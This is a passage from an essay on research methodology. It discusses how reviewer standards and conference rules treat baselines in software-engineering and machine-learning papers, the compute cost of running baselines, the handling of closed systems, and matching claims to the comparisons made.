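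ACM SIGSOFT, the software-engineering branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, publishes standards for reviewers. *The General Standard* applies to every study that collects and analyzes data, and a companion standard covers research that invents new tools. The companion standard requires researchers to compare their tool with at least one state-of-the-art alternative or benchmark, or explain convincingly why they can't. This requirement is the firmest of the three, but a paper that compares its tool only with another neural model could still meet it.

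Conferences mostly leave it to reviewers to judge baselines. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, but its general criteria don't mention baselines. For "Use-Inspired" papers, which address a particular practical need, it tells reviewers to expect new methods to be compared with both baseline machine-learning methods and any commonly used alternatives without machine learning. This rule addresses papers that compare only with rule-based systems and papers that compare only with neural ones, but it applies to just one category of paper. ACL (2023), a leading conference on language technology, told reviewers to check that the baseline was strong and well tuned if a paper's performance was one of its strengths.

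On the review form for AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, reviewers can mark a contribution as only "somewhat significant" if it reports gains without baselines, and "not significant" if it lacks key comparisons or its results are similar to the baselines. A team that runs a strong baseline and reports a tie can therefore get the same mark as a team that leaves the comparison out, which gives researchers little reason to look for strong baselines.

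None of these conference rules makes a missing baseline automatic grounds for rejection. NeurIPS also has authors complete a checklist, but tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of its questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Checklists can still change behavior. Pineau and colleagues, cited by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, found that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose above 75 percent, although sharing remained optional. Other things may also have changed between the two years. It is also harder for a reviewer to tell whether a paper's baseline is strong than whether the paper has code.

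McGreivy and Hakim argue that reviewers should be able to reject a paper for poor practice in its comparisons, but not for failing to beat a baseline.

### The cost of running everything

Running a full set of baselines can take several times as much compute as running the new method alone. The equal-budget baseline uses as much compute as the new method by definition, and a competing neural model and an ablation may each use about the same amount.

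Other baselines add little work. At the running times in Wang and colleagues' study, ten runs on their 130 Defects4J classes would take about 3,500 hours for their test generator, CAT, and 325 for EvoSuite, so including EvoSuite would add about 9 percent to the running time. NoException needs only the tests that a tool has already written. Ellington and colleagues showed that a language model can also write the simple baseline.

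Researchers can save on the expensive runs by using a random sample of the tasks, as long as they draw it before they see any results. They can also reuse attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 20 attempts and 3 correct answers, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or about 60 percent. One batch of 20 attempts therefore gives the baseline's score at every budget up to 20. This only works when a test can pick out a correct answer.

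A small research group may still lack the resources to run all of these baselines. It can make a narrower claim or name the baselines it skipped.

### Endless requests from reviewers

Daumé wrote that asking for more baselines had become a way to get any paper rejected, and the problem persists. Slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) reproduce a chart from LazyReview, a dataset of lazy reviewer comments. Its categories include "Missing Comparison", "Extra Experiment" and "Not SOTA" (not state of the art).

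Matching baselines to claims also protects authors. A reviewer who asks for another baseline should be able to point to a claim in the paper that it might refute, and authors can reasonably decline if there is none. Under the ACM SIGSOFT standards, reviewers shouldn't request analyses unrelated to a study's purpose. They also shouldn't criticize a paper for omitting a rival that isn't public, and before asking for a comparison they should check that the rival is "actually available and functional".

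Another solution is to agree on the baselines before the experiment. The software-maintenance conference ICSME (2026) has a track for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the methods and planned analyses before the researchers carry them out. Reviewers who have approved the baselines have little excuse to ask for more after seeing the results. McGreivy and Hakim propose guaranteeing publication to approved studies that follow their plan, which would also remove much of the incentive to choose a weak baseline.

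### New ideas that still lose

A new idea may need years of work before it can beat a method that others have spent decades improving. If reviewers rejected every idea that lost to its baseline, they would discard some good ones early. The neural search models that Lin criticized mostly failed to beat tuned keyword search, but pretrained models later beat it by a wide margin.

Researchers can publish such an idea without hiding the comparison. NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly original ideas that are too large to validate in one paper, although the claims still need strong support. Its theory papers need no experiments. Under the ACM SIGSOFT standard for new tools, reviewers should expect less from the experiments when the tool is more innovative.

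In each case the authors can say that their method currently loses to the strong baseline and explain why it might improve. Including that baseline still helps them, because later researchers can use it to tell when the idea has started to work.

### Systems that nobody outside can rerun

Some competing systems are commercial products whose owners keep the code private, update it without notice or withdraw it. Open code can also be hard to use. Nicolae and colleagues had to patch the earlier neural fuzzers and update the libraries those fuzzers used, some of which were already unavailable when the fuzzers' papers appeared. They left out MTFuzz because it has to compile each program in five ways.

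The software-engineering guidelines treat testing a closed system as valid science, but rate the contribution as weaker when less of the system is open to inspection. They recommend adding an open model as a baseline, preferably one with public training data, so that others can repeat at least part of the study. Open models often trail the best commercial ones, as the guidelines acknowledge, so an open baseline can't replace a comparison with the strongest competing model.

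If the only score available for a competing method is a published one, the results table should mark it as coming from another paper. Readers shouldn't treat the difference between that score and the new method's as a measured gain, because the budget, prompts or test items may have differed.

### When a few baselines are enough

Some claims need only one or two baselines. A team that has made EvoSuite run faster without losing coverage can compare the new version with the old one. A paper that claims only that a component helps within one system needs an ablation and repeated runs.

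Negative claims can also be narrow. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for example, needed to compare only the neural models they were testing with some simple baselines. In a study like theirs, though, the neural models are the ones at risk of a weak setup, so it helps to involve the models' developers.

The title and abstract must claim no more than the experiment supports, since many readers see nothing else. Claiming "twice as fast as the current version of EvoSuite at equal coverage" requires one baseline, while claiming "state-of-the-art test generation" requires nearly all of them.
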